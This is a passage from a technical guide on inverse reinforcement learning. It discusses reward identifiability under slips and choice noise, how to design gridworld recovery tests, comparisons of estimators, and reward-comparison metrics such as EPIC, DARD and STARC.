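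The two-room environment gives a more reassuring result for errors in the assumed transitions, at least when the reward depends only on the room. If the true slip probability is 0.1 and the observer assumes 0.11, the inferred reward gap between the rooms is 1.026 times the true one. But when the slip probability is close to 1/2, a small error can reverse the sign of the gap. If the true probability is 0.49 and the observer assumes 0.51, the inferred gap is the right size, but the observer wrongly concludes that the demonstrator prefers A.

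The 2024 paper also considers small errors in the observed policy. At p = 0.1, the demonstrator aims for B 50.02 percent of the time with a reward gap of 0.001, and 49.98 percent of the time with a gap of −0.001. Opposite preferences therefore produce almost the same behaviour. Requiring all rewards to have the same overall size doesn't solve this, because a reward can consist mostly of shaping, which has no effect on behaviour, and include only a very small real preference.

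These are worst-case results over a very large set of rewards. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a narrower set might avoid some of them if it contains the true reward, as in the two rooms, where the error was 2.6 percent. Chan and colleagues (2021), cited by Skalse, simulated many biases from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong model of the demonstrator can cause large errors in the reward, but that these errors shrink as the model improves.

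### When the risk-neutral model is good enough

Risk attitudes matter little when outcomes are nearly certain or when each gamble is small compared with what the demonstrator already has. With nothing in hand, Ben would swap the gamble for a sure 25. With 1,000 in hand, he would want 49.4, close to the 50 a risk-neutral demonstrator would want. Over a long episode in which each slip loses him little, a risk-neutral model of Ben would be close to correct.

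A richer model also needs more data. Participant 2's risk envelope came from one minute of driving. It gave several poor predictions when the cars were five or six lengths apart and there was little danger, which Singh and colleagues attribute to overfitting. For five of the ten drivers, allowing for risk reduced the distance error by less than 10 percent. That may be too small a gain to justify the extra parameters if the aim is only to predict the next few seconds.

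Good predictions are weaker evidence that the reward is right. For participant 2, the two models gave the penalty for falling behind similar shares of the total weight, 52 and 56 percent. For participant 5, the risk-sensitive model gave it 64 percent and the risk-neutral model 23 percent, although their errors in predicting distance differed by only 13 percent. Nobody knows this driver's true weights, but at least one estimate must be far off.

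## Running a recovery test in a gridworld

In a gridworld, unlike in a driving study, the researcher knows the true reward. A basic recovery test has six steps:

1. Choose a grid, a true reward, a discount factor and a slip probability.
2. Compute the demonstrator's policy for that reward and slip probability.
3. Generate demonstrations from the policy, recording the current cell, the direction the demonstrator aimed for and the cell where it landed.
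4. Run the IRL method on the demonstrations.
5. Compare the recovered reward with the true one.
6. Repeat with new random seeds, then with other slip probabilities.

The researcher has to recompute the policy for each slip probability, because slips can change which action is best. Running the method once on the exact policy also helps, because it removes sampling error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) describes such a run, in which the method received the best action for every cell of a 16 × 16 grid. The recovered reward led to the same action as the true one in 94 percent of cells. Its cosine similarity to the true reward was 0.85, where 1 means the two are proportional and unrelated rewards score about 0. More demonstrations could not have closed this gap, since the method already had the whole policy.

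### How the set-up affects the result

Researchers define slips in different ways. Alger's (2017) Python programs for testing IRL use a "wind" of 0.3, meaning that 30 percent of moves go in a random direction. A random move still has a one in four chance of going in the intended direction, so the slip probability is 0.225. In a 16 × 16 grid from *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 30 percent of moves are also random, but they never go in the intended direction, so the slip probability is 0.3.

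Small grids are quick to solve and easy to inspect, but most of their cells are on the edge. In a 5 × 5 grid, 16 of the 25 cells are edge cells, compared with 60 of 256 in a 16 × 16 grid. An agent that tries to move off the grid stays where it is, which can remove the chessboard ambiguity described earlier. A reward that is identifiable on a small walled grid may therefore be ambiguous in an environment without walls.

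The starting cell and the length of the trajectories determine which of the demonstrator's choices appear in the data. In a 3 × 3 grid from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), all five demonstrations start in the top left corner and go around an obstacle worth −30 to reach a goal worth 100. Because they all avoid the obstacle, they give little evidence of exactly how low its reward is. The paper's method returns a probability distribution for each cell's reward, so the researcher can see which rewards the data leave uncertain. Random starting cells cover more of the grid, but they can make a method look more reliable than it would be with a real demonstrator who always starts from the same place. Longer trajectories may add little information, because an agent that can stay at its goal will spend most of the extra steps there.

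Features can make the test easier than the real problem. The 16 × 16 grid with a slip probability of 0.3 has one feature for each 2 × 2 block of cells, which reduces the number of unknown rewards from 256 to 64. The true reward is also built from these features, so the test cannot show what happens when rewards vary within a block.

The discount factor has to match the demonstrator's behaviour. In Alger's MaxEnt example, the agent starts in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid, and only the opposite corner, eight moves away, has a reward. The demonstrator heads steadily towards it, but the fitted model has a discount factor of 0.01, which makes a reward on the eighth move worth one part in 100 trillion of an immediate one. The method can account for the demonstrator's progress only by placing rewards along the way, so it will tend to return rewards that rise gradually towards the goal, when the true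 reward is only in the corner. The demonstrator is also suboptimal, because it picks at random between the two directions that lead towards the goal, even at an edge where one of them runs into a wall.

Alger's program also records the direction in which the agent moved after any wind, although its transition model already includes the wind. MaxEnt is unaffected because it uses only the cells visited. A method that fits the agent's choices would count the wind twice. In the two-room environment, treating the recorded move as the intended one would shrink the inferred reward gap from 1 to 0.79 at p = 0.1, and to 0.40 at p = 0.3, even if the method were given the exact value of p.

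The researcher has to decide whether to give the method the true slip probability, p. Doing so tests reward inference alone, but it leaves out the errors that come from estimating p. A second run with an estimated p shows how much those errors affect the recovered reward.

### Three estimators, with and without wind

*The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (O'Briant, 2024) compares two explanations for a demonstrator's apparent mistakes. Under "preference shocks", hidden shocks to the value of each action make the agent's choices vary, and every move goes where the agent aimed. The shocks work as in Rust's model, except that they are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Under "wind shocks", the agent always aims for the best action but moves at random 30 percent of the time. A random move can be any of five actions, including staying put, and matches the intended one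 a fifth of the time, so the slip probability is 0.24.

She used 5 × 5 grids, random starting cells, trajectories of 10 steps and a discount factor of 0.95. Each trial had 10, 50 or 100 trajectories, giving 100, 500 or 1,000 observations, and she ran 20 trials in each condition. She tested three estimators:

- Rust's estimator, described earlier, always assumed preference shocks, even when the data came from the wind condition.
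- Projection IRL, from Abbeel and Ng, tries a reward, simulates an agent that maximises it, and compares how often the agent and the demonstrator visit each feature. The difference determines which reward to try next.
- Linear programming IRL, based on Ng and Russell's work, adds up such differences over many rounds. It gives a feature a reward of 1 if the total is above 1.2, −1 if it is below −1.2, and 0 otherwise.

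The two IRL methods simulated whichever kind of shock had produced the data, and they knew the strength of the wind.

In the simplest grid, the centre cell is worth 1, the cells to its left and right are worth 0.95, and all others are worth −1. O'Briant rescaled the estimates to run from −1 to 1. With only three features, the test therefore measures which features come out highest and lowest, and where the remaining one falls between them. The average estimates for the two side cells, with a true value of 0.95, were:

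| Estimator | Shocks, 100 observations | Shocks, 500 | Shocks, 1,000 | Wind, 100 observations | Wind, 500 | Wind, 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rust | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 | −0.77 | −0.76 | −0.87 |
| Projection | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Linear programming | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Linear programming can return only −1, 0 or 1, so its average of 0.95, with the reported standard deviation of 0.22, means that it returned 1 in 19 trials and 0 in the other. Under wind, the projection method's estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.65 at 1,000 observations. In some trials it ranked the side cells above the centre.

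The other two grids have more features. In the four-feature grid, the cells beside the centre are worth 0.99, the corners −1 and the remaining cells 0.94. In the five-feature grid, three features have similar values of 0.36, 0.36 and 0.33. The centre is worth 1 in both. With 1,000 observations, the average estimates were:

| Grid and true value | Rust, shocks | Projection, shocks | Linear prog., shocks | Rust, wind | Projection, wind | Linear prog., wind |
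| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four features: 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.60 | −0.80 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Four features: 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 | −0.87 | −0.08 | −0.80 |
| Four features: −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.36 | −0.84 | −0.60 |
| Five features: 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| Five features: 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Five features: 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.16 | −0.10 |
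| Five features: −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.96 | −1 |

Under preference shocks, Rust's estimator and the projection method came close to the true values, although neither could reliably distinguish 0.99 from 0.94. O'Briant reports that the projection method solved up to 20 times fewer planning problems than Rust's estimator and ran up to 27 times faster, but those figures come from the smallest dataset on the simplest grid. On the five-feature grid with 1,000 observations, the projection method took 386 seconds and Rust's estimator took 66.

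### Why the wind data said so little

O'Briant's explanation is that a hard-optimal agent randomly blown off course reveals its best action but not how much worse the others are. With her settings, the agent moves in the best direction 76 percent of the time and takes each of the other four actions 6 percent. These frequencies are the same whether the second-best action is nearly as good as the best or disastrous.

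With preference shocks, as with soft-optimal choice, how often the agent chooses the better of two actions depends on how much more that action is worth. The agent chooses it 64 percent of the time if it is worth 0.5 more, and 92 percent of the time if it is worth 2 more.

More data cannot fix this for a hard-optimal agent, because further visits add no information once the observer knows the best action in each of the 25 cells. The set-up makes the problem worse. A random starting cell is on average only 2.4 moves from the centre, so the agent spends most of a 10-step trajectory trying to stay there.

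### Does wind make identification impossible?

O'Briant concludes that "wind shocks make identification impossible" and that estimates will be biased whatever the method. Her experiments don't support a claim this strong.

Rust's estimator makes the most striking errors because it uses a wrong model of the demonstrator. Under wind, the agent tries to stay at the centre, and the wind carries it left and right as often as up and down. The estimator treats these moves as choices, so it estimates that the side cells are about as bad as the cells above and below, which are worth −1. O'Briant acknowledges that the estimator is misspecified in this condition. Its errors therefore do not show that the data lack the information needed to recover the reward.

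The projection method did simulate the wind correctly, so its errors are better evidence for her claim. But the demonstrator under wind differs from the one under preference shocks in two ways: it slips, and it has no choice noise. Even on a grid without wind, a hard-optimal demonstrator would hide how much worse the other actions are. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the wind or the lack of choice noise caused the failure.

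Her comparison of reward scales also doesn't support her conclusion that at best the order of the rewards can be recovered from the data. She finds that the agent behaves identically under wind with rewards of (1, 0.5, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (10, 5, 0). But the middle reward is halfway between the other two in all three sets, so the comparison shows only that the scale can't be recovered from the agent's behavior. To test whether relative rewards can be, she would have to change the middle reward while keeping the others fixed.

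O'Briant's cliff gridworld suggests that wind can reveal relative rewards. Its cells are worth 100, 50, 0 or −1,000, and the 50 is close to the cliff cells, which are worth −1,000. With preference shocks and no wind, the agent collects the 50 on its way to the 100. The shocks are too small relative to the rewards to change its behavior. When wind makes 30 percent of moves random, the agent mostly skips the 50 and takes a safer route to the 100. When half are random, it pursues neither reward and stays at the bottom of the grid, far from the cliff.

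A simplified version shows what an observer could learn from these changes. Suppose the agent can step onto a cell worth 50 beside the cliff or take a safe route that is otherwise just as good. If it steps onto the cell, its next move carries it over the cliff with probability w/5, where w is the share of random moves. At w = 0.3, the expected loss from falling is 0.06 × 1,000 = 60, so the agent avoids the cell, but at w = 0.2 the loss drops to 40 and the agent steps onto it.

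An observer who doesn't know the rewards can use these choices to estimate the ratio of the loss to the prize. Avoiding the cell at w = 0.3 implies that the loss is more than 1/0.06 = 16.7 times the prize. Taking the prize at w = 0.2 implies that the loss is less than 1/0.04 = 25 times the prize. The true ratio is 20. This is the same idea as bracketing a reward with gambles, which here come from changes in the wind. Even the choice at a single wind level can reveal more than the ranking of the rewards, since it puts a limit on the ratio.

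A hard-optimal demonstrator's behaviour in one windy grid is usually consistent with a range of relative rewards. The range can be very wide in a grid like O'Briant's simplest one, where heading for the centre and staying there is a good policy for many side-cell rewards.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, changed the demonstrator without changing the slips, a comparison that O'Briant's design lacks. One of their environments is a 5 × 5 ice grid where moves slip to one side or the other with a total probability of 0.2. Holes give a reward of −10, and two prizes are each worth a whole number from 0 to 4, so there are 25 possible reward functions. The researchers gave the observer the correct model of the demonstrator and calculated the probability of each reward function given the demonstrations.

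They first ran this kind of test on 20 randomly generated environments with random transitions. A demonstrator with the right amount of exponential choice noise revealed the reward better than a hard-optimal one, and the advantage grew as trajectories lengthened from 3 steps to 30. Results on the ice grid were similar. They also proved that in some one-state problems a hard-optimal demonstrator reveals nothing about the reward, while a noisy one reveals it completely. These results support the view that the lack of choice noise, more than the wind, limited what O'Briant's demonstrations could reveal.

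### Noise added to the demonstrations

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards*, Perdikis (2023) tested how well MaxEnt IRL tolerates imperfect demonstrations. The agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid from one corner to the opposite one, with a discount factor of 0.9. Perdikis computed an optimal policy, generated 200 trajectories with some kind of noise, and fitted a reward to them, repeating the test 100 times for each noise setting.

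With "random events", every move has a fixed chance of being random. With "random bias", each action's probability in each cell has a fixed chance of becoming 1/4. Perdikis then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and all 200 trajectories follow the same distorted policy. With "sparse noise", most settings mix good trajectories with bad ones in which the agent takes a non-optimal action half the time.

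To see whether a recovered reward was still useful, Perdikis computed the best policy for it and checked whether an agent following that policy reached the goal:

| Noise | Highest level tested | Runs that missed the goal | Largest average change in the reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random events | 80% of moves | None below 70%, 2 of 100 at 70%, 17 of 100 at 80% | About 120% |
| Random bias | 40% of action probabilities | Some even at 5%, more from 15% | About 35% |
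| Sparse noise | 80% of trajectories | None | Just over 60% |

Random bias changed the rewards least but did the most harm to behaviour, probably because independent mistakes partly average out over 200 trajectories, while a distortion shared by all of them looks like a preference. For example, if the distorted policy keeps sending the agent back to the same cell, MaxEnt will tend to give that cell a high reward.

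The last column compares each noisy fit with Perdikis's fit to clean demonstrations, not with the true reward. If MaxEnt puts reward in the wrong place even with clean data, a noisy fit that repeats the mistake gets a perfect score. The thesis therefore measures how much noise changes the reward MaxEnt recovers, but not whether that reward was right without noise. The goal check doesn't depend on the clean fit, but it is easy to pass because many wrong rewards also lead to the goal.

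The results are also weak evidence of how well MaxEnt works with random transitions. A random event has the same effect on a trajectory as a slip, but the demonstrator chose its policy without accounting for random events. An agent that expected 80 percent of its moves to be random might take a different route, as O'Briant's agent does near the cliff.

### Varying slips and choice noise separately

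A better experiment would cross several slip probabilities with several levels of choice noise. The simplified cliff shows why both matter. Suppose the observer compares a hard-optimal demonstrator with a soft-optimal one whose λ is known to be 20, without wind and with w = 0.3:

| Demonstrator | Without wind | With wind | What the two together show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard-optimal | Always takes the prize | Never takes the prize | The loss is more than 16.7 times the prize |
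| Soft-optimal | Takes the prize 92% of the time | Takes the prize 38% of the time | The prize is worth 50 and the loss is 1,000 |

Without wind, stepping onto the cell carries no risk, so the soft-optimal demonstrator's choices can be used to infer the value of the prize but not the loss from the cliff. With wind, the size of that loss affects how often the demonstrator steps onto the cell, and because its choices are noisy, their frequencies can be used to estimate the loss. O'Briant's two conditions correspond roughly to the top right and bottom left results, so she never tested the combination that identifies both rewards.

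Choice noise helps only in moderation. In the two rooms at p = 0.1, with a reward that depends only on the room, the observer needs about this many choices to estimate the gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.1:

| λ | Aims for B | Choices needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 99.9999% | 870,000 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 2,600 |
| 0.3 | 91.7% | 230 |
| 1 | 67.3% | 880 |
| 3 | 56.0% | 7,000 |

When the noise level λ is very small, the demonstrator almost never makes the mistakes that would reveal the size of the gap, and when λ is large, its choices are close to random. A method tested at only one noise level could therefore look excellent or useless, depending on the level chosen.

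A practical design might use a 5 × 5 grid with a cliff and test three slip probabilities (0, 0.1 and 0.3) with each of three demonstrators, giving nine conditions. One demonstrator would always choose an optimal action, and the other two would have moderate and high choice noise. In every condition, the demonstrator should know the slip probability and plan for it. A separate run could use a demonstrator that plans as if it never slips, to isolate the effect of mistaken beliefs from those of slip probability and choice noise.

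The researcher should draw a new true reward for each seed and use the same rewards in all nine conditions. O'Briant used one reward per grid, so her trials show how estimates vary with the data but not whether the results depend on her choice of rewards. Twenty trials are also too few when estimates vary as much as the projection method's did under wind. With a standard deviation of 0.65, the average of 20 trials has a standard error of 0.15, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 170 trials.

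Within each condition, the researcher can separate the causes of error by changing one thing at a time:

- Fit the exact policy, with the correct model of the demonstrator and the true slip probability. Any remaining error comes from ambiguity in the reward or from a fault in the algorithm.
- Replace the policy with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 recorded steps. The added error comes from limited data and should shrink as the data grow.
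- Replace the true slip probability with an estimate.
- Fit a wrong model of the demonstrator, such as one that treats slips as choices. This error may persist with any amount of data, as it did for Rust's estimator under wind.

Scoring a guess made from the prior alone, without any demonstrations, is also useful. Chan and colleagues found that fitting the usual exponential rule to a demonstrator with a different bias can give a worse result than keeping the prior, so a method that beats other IRL methods may still be worse than no inference.

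## Scoring a recovered reward

Different scores can rank the same recovered rewards in opposite orders. The agent beside the pit is a useful test case. As before, the prize above it is worth 10, the pit to its left −10 and the floors to its right and below 5 each, collected on the step after landing, when the game ends, and γ is 0.9. At p = 0.2, a hard-optimal demonstrator always aims up. Suppose three IRL methods return these rewards:

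- The shaped copy is the true reward plus shaping, with a potential of zero in the middle and twice each outer cell's worth elsewhere. The prize is now worth −10, the pit 10 and each floor −5, but the agent also gets 18 for moving onto the prize, −18 for the pit and 9 for a floor.
- The averaged reward gives 6.75 for aiming up, 4.95 for right, 3.15 for down and −5.85 for left, which are the true Q-values at p = 0.2. The outer cells are worth nothing.
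- The observed-action reward gives 1 for aiming up and 0 for everything else.

### Cell by cell

The shaped copy is the only one of the three rewards that leads to the right move at every slip probability, but it would look like a complete failure in side-by-side heat maps of the outer cells. Its correlation with the true reward is −1, and its mean absolute error is 15 per cell. The other two rewards are 0 in every outer cell, so their error is only 7.5.

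A small cell-by-cell error can also mislead. As Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*, a tiny reward and its negative are almost equal in every cell but rank all policies in opposite orders. Comparing cells makes sense if the method returns a state-only reward and the environment identifies such rewards up to a constant. In that case, the researcher should subtract each reward map's average before comparing them.

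Some researchers correlate the returns of whole episodes instead, since shaping changes every return from a given start by the same amount. The method fails when the starting state varies. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) tried it on a point moving along a line in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, and measured a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1.

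### Agreement and regret

Policy agreement is the share of cells in which the true and recovered rewards have the same best action. All three rewards score 100 percent at p = 0.2. Every disagreement counts equally, although aiming right instead of up would lower the agent's return by 1.8 and aiming left would lower it by 12.6.

Regret measures the return lost by planning with the recovered reward instead of the true one. It is the best possible return minus the resulting policy's return, both measured under the true reward. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the expected value difference and computes it for both the best deterministic policy and a soft-optimal one. The result for the soft-optimal policy also depends on the scale of the recovered reward.

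At p = 0.2 all three rewards have zero regret. At p = 0.5 the best move is "right", worth 5.625. The shaped copy leads the agent to that move, but the averaged and observed-action rewards still lead it to move "up", which is worth 3.375. Their regret is therefore 2.25, a third of the 6.75 between the best and worst moves. A transfer test at p = 0.3 would not have revealed this regret, because "up" remains the best move until p reaches 1/3.

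Regret also depends on how well the planner works. In a small grid the researcher can compute the best policy exactly, but in a large environment a good reward can score badly because training failed. A bad reward can also score well if the researcher scores the imitator that an adversarial method trains alongside the reward. Gleave and colleagues tested two versions of adversarial IRL in a maze where a point has to get around a wall. The imitators had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward. New agents trained on the learned rewards had returns of −27.3 and −30.7. The return-only MuJoCo tests could not have detected such a failure.

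### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing rewards directly, without planning. Their measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), has three steps:

1. Remove shaping. Choose a distribution over states and another over actions, draw S, S′ and A independently from them, and replace the reward for each transition with C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]. The first term in the brackets cancels the potential of s′, the second cancels the potential of s, and the third removes any constant.
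2. Normalise the scale by dividing each adjusted reward by its standard deviation over a chosen set of transitions, known as the coverage distribution.
3. Measure the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards over those transitions. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

To apply this to the small grid, we add a sixth state for the end of the game and weight every combination of state, action and next state equally. After step 1, the true reward is 7.5 for landing on the prize, 3 for a floor, −10.5 for the pit, and −1.5 for the middle or the end. The shaped copy has the same values, so its distance from the true reward is 0. The averaged and observed-action rewards have correlations of −0.04 and −0.05 with the true reward, and both are at a distance of 0.72 from it.

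The EPIC formula contains no transition probabilities. It also compares rewards for impossible transitions, such as a jump from the pit to the prize, because these might be possible in another environment. EPIC can therefore detect differences that a test without slips would miss. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for a 3 × 3 grid. Both have the same best policy when moves never slip, but when slips are likely, the best policy under one of them takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid a cliff with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

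The drawback is that a learned reward can have arbitrary values for transitions that never occurred in training. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises this objection and proposes a variant, DARD, that uses the transition probabilities to remove shaping. Skalse and colleagues show that impossible transitions can still affect DARD.

### Why EPIC can miss opposite rewards

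EPIC removes shaping but not successor redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing their average. For example, in the two rooms at p = 0.1, one reward might give 1 for each step that begins in B and another −1. If both also give 1 whenever the demonstrator lands where it aimed and −9 whenever it slips, this shared term averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so the two rewards still rank all policies in opposite orders. But the shared term dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance is only 0.09. Making the term ten times larger reduces the distance to 0.009.

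Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on regret that is proportional to the EPIC distance. It holds under any transition probabilities, provided that the coverage distribution includes the transitions that the best policies make. But the limit is also proportional to the overall size of the reward, which redistribution can inflate. For this pair, starting in B, the limit is over 600, while the difference between the best and worst policies is 7.2. Skalse and colleagues argue that regret should be measured relative to that difference, and prove that EPIC does not guarantee a limit on this relative regret in any environment.

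### STARC

Their own measures, called STARC (standardised reward comparison), take the transition probabilities as an input:

1. Remove both shaping and redistribution. One way is to choose a fixed policy, compute its value function V under the reward, and replace the reward for each state and action with the average of R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) − V(s) over the real next states. The result is how much better the action is than the policy's average.
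2. Normalise the scale by dividing by the size of the result, such as the square root of its sum of squares.
3. Measure the distance between the two normalised rewards. Half the straight-line distance gives the same scale as EPIC.

If the fixed policy chooses moves at random, the middle cell of the small grid is worth 2.25. At p = 0.2, step 1 turns the true reward into 4.5 for up, 2.7 for right, 0.9 for down and −8.1 for left. The shaped copy and the averaged reward give the same four numbers. The observed-action reward gives 0.75 for up and −0.25 for each of the others. The full comparison is:

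| Reward | Error per outer cell | EPIC | STARC at p = 0.2 | Regret at p = 0.2 | STARC at p = 0.5 | Regret at p = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shaped copy | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Averaged | 7.5 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 2.25 |
| Observed-action | 7.5 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.61 | 2.25 |

For the two opposite rewards in the two rooms, the STARC distance is 1, the maximum.

A STARC distance of 0 means that two rewards produce the same ranking of policies in the chosen environment. For other distances, Skalse and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. Suppose an agent switches to a policy that scores at least as well under the recovered reward. The true return it loses, as a share of the difference in true return between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. Some such switch always loses at least a smaller constant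 times the distance. The constants depend on the environment and the version of STARC, so a distance of 0.1 does not guarantee a loss of at most 10 percent.

The observed-action reward has zero regret, but its distance is 0.48 because it gives the same score to aiming right and aiming left. An agent that failed to discover "up" could therefore aim left instead of right and lose 10.8, out of a gap of 12.6 between the best and worst moves.

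The limits apply only to the transition probabilities used in the calculation. The averaged reward scores 0 at p = 0.2, but its score could be different at p = 0.5. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the transition probabilities of the environment where the reward will be used. If that environment is unknown, an EPIC distance of 0 with full coverage is safer evidence, because the rewards then differ only by shaping and scale. A large EPIC distance may still be harmless in the environment where the reward is used.

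### How well distances predict returns

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and random transitions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC measure that shares their last two steps. A different norm raised the STARC correlation to 0.873.

Distances estimated from samples can be far too high. In a simulated robot-arm task, the researchers estimated a STARC distance of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, between the true reward and a shaped copy. The correct distance was 0. They attribute the error to noise that can only add to the total. The estimates still ranked the test rewards correctly. Scoring a known shaped copy alongside the recovered reward would show how much of the estimated distance is noise.

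The coverage distribution also affects the EPIC distance. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward for their maze that matches the true one except near a "mirage", a spot far from the goal where the reward is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on expert transitions, but 0.397 on transitions from a mixture of expert and random behaviour. An agent trained on this reward did as badly as those trained on the adversarial rewards. Rewards learned from direct labels or from comparisons had distances below 0.07 under the mixture and led to near-expert returns, even after the researchers moved the wall.

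Later evidence is less favourable to EPIC. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which examines methods that repeatedly revise a reward, found almost no relation between EPIC distance and benchmark score, although *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, treats a lower distance as a sign of a better reward model. The rank correlations were −0.08 on one set of robot tasks and +0.08 on another. All the transitions came from competent policies, which is the kind of coverage that missed the mirage. A reward can also train a robot well without ranking policies as the reference reward does, so the result is stronger evidence against using EPIC to predict training success than against using it to measure recovery.

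A distance can also show that a reward is too specific. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learned separate rewards for different ways of bending a robot arm towards a target. Each learned reward was far from the true reward, which depends on the fingertip's position but not on how the arm bends. Taking the highest of the learned rewards at each point reduced the distance.

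### Sets and posteriors

Some methods return every reward that fits the demonstrations, or a probability distribution over rewards. A single distance to the true reward is not enough to score such an answer. The researcher should check whether it includes the true reward, how wide it is, and how much return an agent could lose by planning with any reward in it.

The two-room example shows why the width of a set of recovered rewards is misleading on its own. At p = 0.1, the rewards that fit a soft-optimal demonstrator give d for being in B and 0.72(1 − d) for aiming for B, and the true d is 1. At p = 0.3, an agent planning with one of these rewards aims for B if d is below 2 and for A if it is above 2. Suppose one method returns every d from 0 to 1.9, and another returns every d from 1.9 to 2.1. The first set is almost ten times as wide, but it contains the true d and its worst-case regret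 is 0. The second set doesn't contain the true d, and its worst-case regret is 3.6, which is the full difference between the best and worst policies.

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) uses the Hausdorff distance to compare an estimated feasible set with the correct one. Each reward in either set has a gap to the closest reward in the other set, and the Hausdorff distance is the largest of these gaps. It measures how accurately a method has estimated the set, but not how ambiguous the reward is, because the correct set may be very wide.

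Metelli and colleagues prove that if rewards need only lie between −1 and 1, a small error in the transition probabilities changes the feasible set only slightly. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state removes ambiguity, but it can make the feasible set more sensitive to such errors. In their example, the estimated probability falls on the wrong side of one half, which reverses the inferred ranking. The distance between the true and estimated feasible sets is then at least 1, however small the error. The same reversal occurs in the two rooms when the observer mistakes a slip probability of 0.49 for 0.51.

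If the data leave parts of the environment unvisited, even the correct set of rewards is uncertain. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) therefore estimates two sets, a smaller one inside the correct set and a larger one that contains it, and requires both estimates to be within a chosen Hausdorff distance of their targets with high probability. For each reward in a set, Kim and colleagues measure how far the truly optimal behaviour falls short of the best behaviour under that reward, and they score the set by the largest shortfall. This score can be 0 even if the set is missing many rewards that it should contain.

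Bayesian IRL starts from a prior distribution over rewards and updates it with the demonstrations. If the resulting 90 percent intervals are well calibrated, they contain the true value in about 90 percent of repeated tests with true rewards drawn from the prior. Measured coverage would usually fall between 84 and 96 percent in 100 independent tests, but could fall anywhere from about 77 to 100 percent in 20. Good coverage does not show that the method learned much, because intervals taken from the prior would also have it. The researcher should therefore report how much narrower the intervals are than those from the prior.

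Intervals can also be too narrow. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared three methods on a gridworld with nine unknown rewards. Two of them, both sampling methods, gave matching distributions. The third, AVRIL, is a faster approximation, and it assigned extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the goal and the obstacle. AVRIL estimates a single Q-function and ties the rewards to it, which leaves out most of the uncertainty. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead models the uncertainty in the Q-values and derives the distribution of rewards from it.

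Learning more about the reward does not always reduce regret. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested methods that choose where the next demonstration should start. In a 10 × 10 grid with two possible starting cells, a method that targeted regret reached zero true regret by step 50. Two others, including one that targeted uncertainty about the reward, had higher regret. In an 8 × 8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, both kinds of method did about equally well at reducing regret and at learning the reward. A score on only one of these measures is therefore not enough to draw conclusions about the other.

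### Questions to ask about a claim of recovery

- Which standard does the claim meet? Zero regret in the training environment supports a claim about imitation, but not one about the demonstrator's preferences.
- Whose transition probabilities did the researcher use? The demonstrator's beliefs, the IRL method's model and the model used for scoring can all differ, and a wrong model shared by the last two can hide an error in the reward.
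- Which environments did the test include? At least one should have a different best policy from the demonstrator's environment. Otherwise even a reward that pays only for the observed actions can pass.
- How many seeds were there, and what changed between them? New demonstrations, new true rewards and new starting points for the optimiser test different things. Twenty runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.
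- What did the researcher compare the result with? The target should be the true reward and not a representative chosen for convenience. Useful baselines are a guess from the prior, a random reward, and r̂ = λ log π, which only restates the behaviour.
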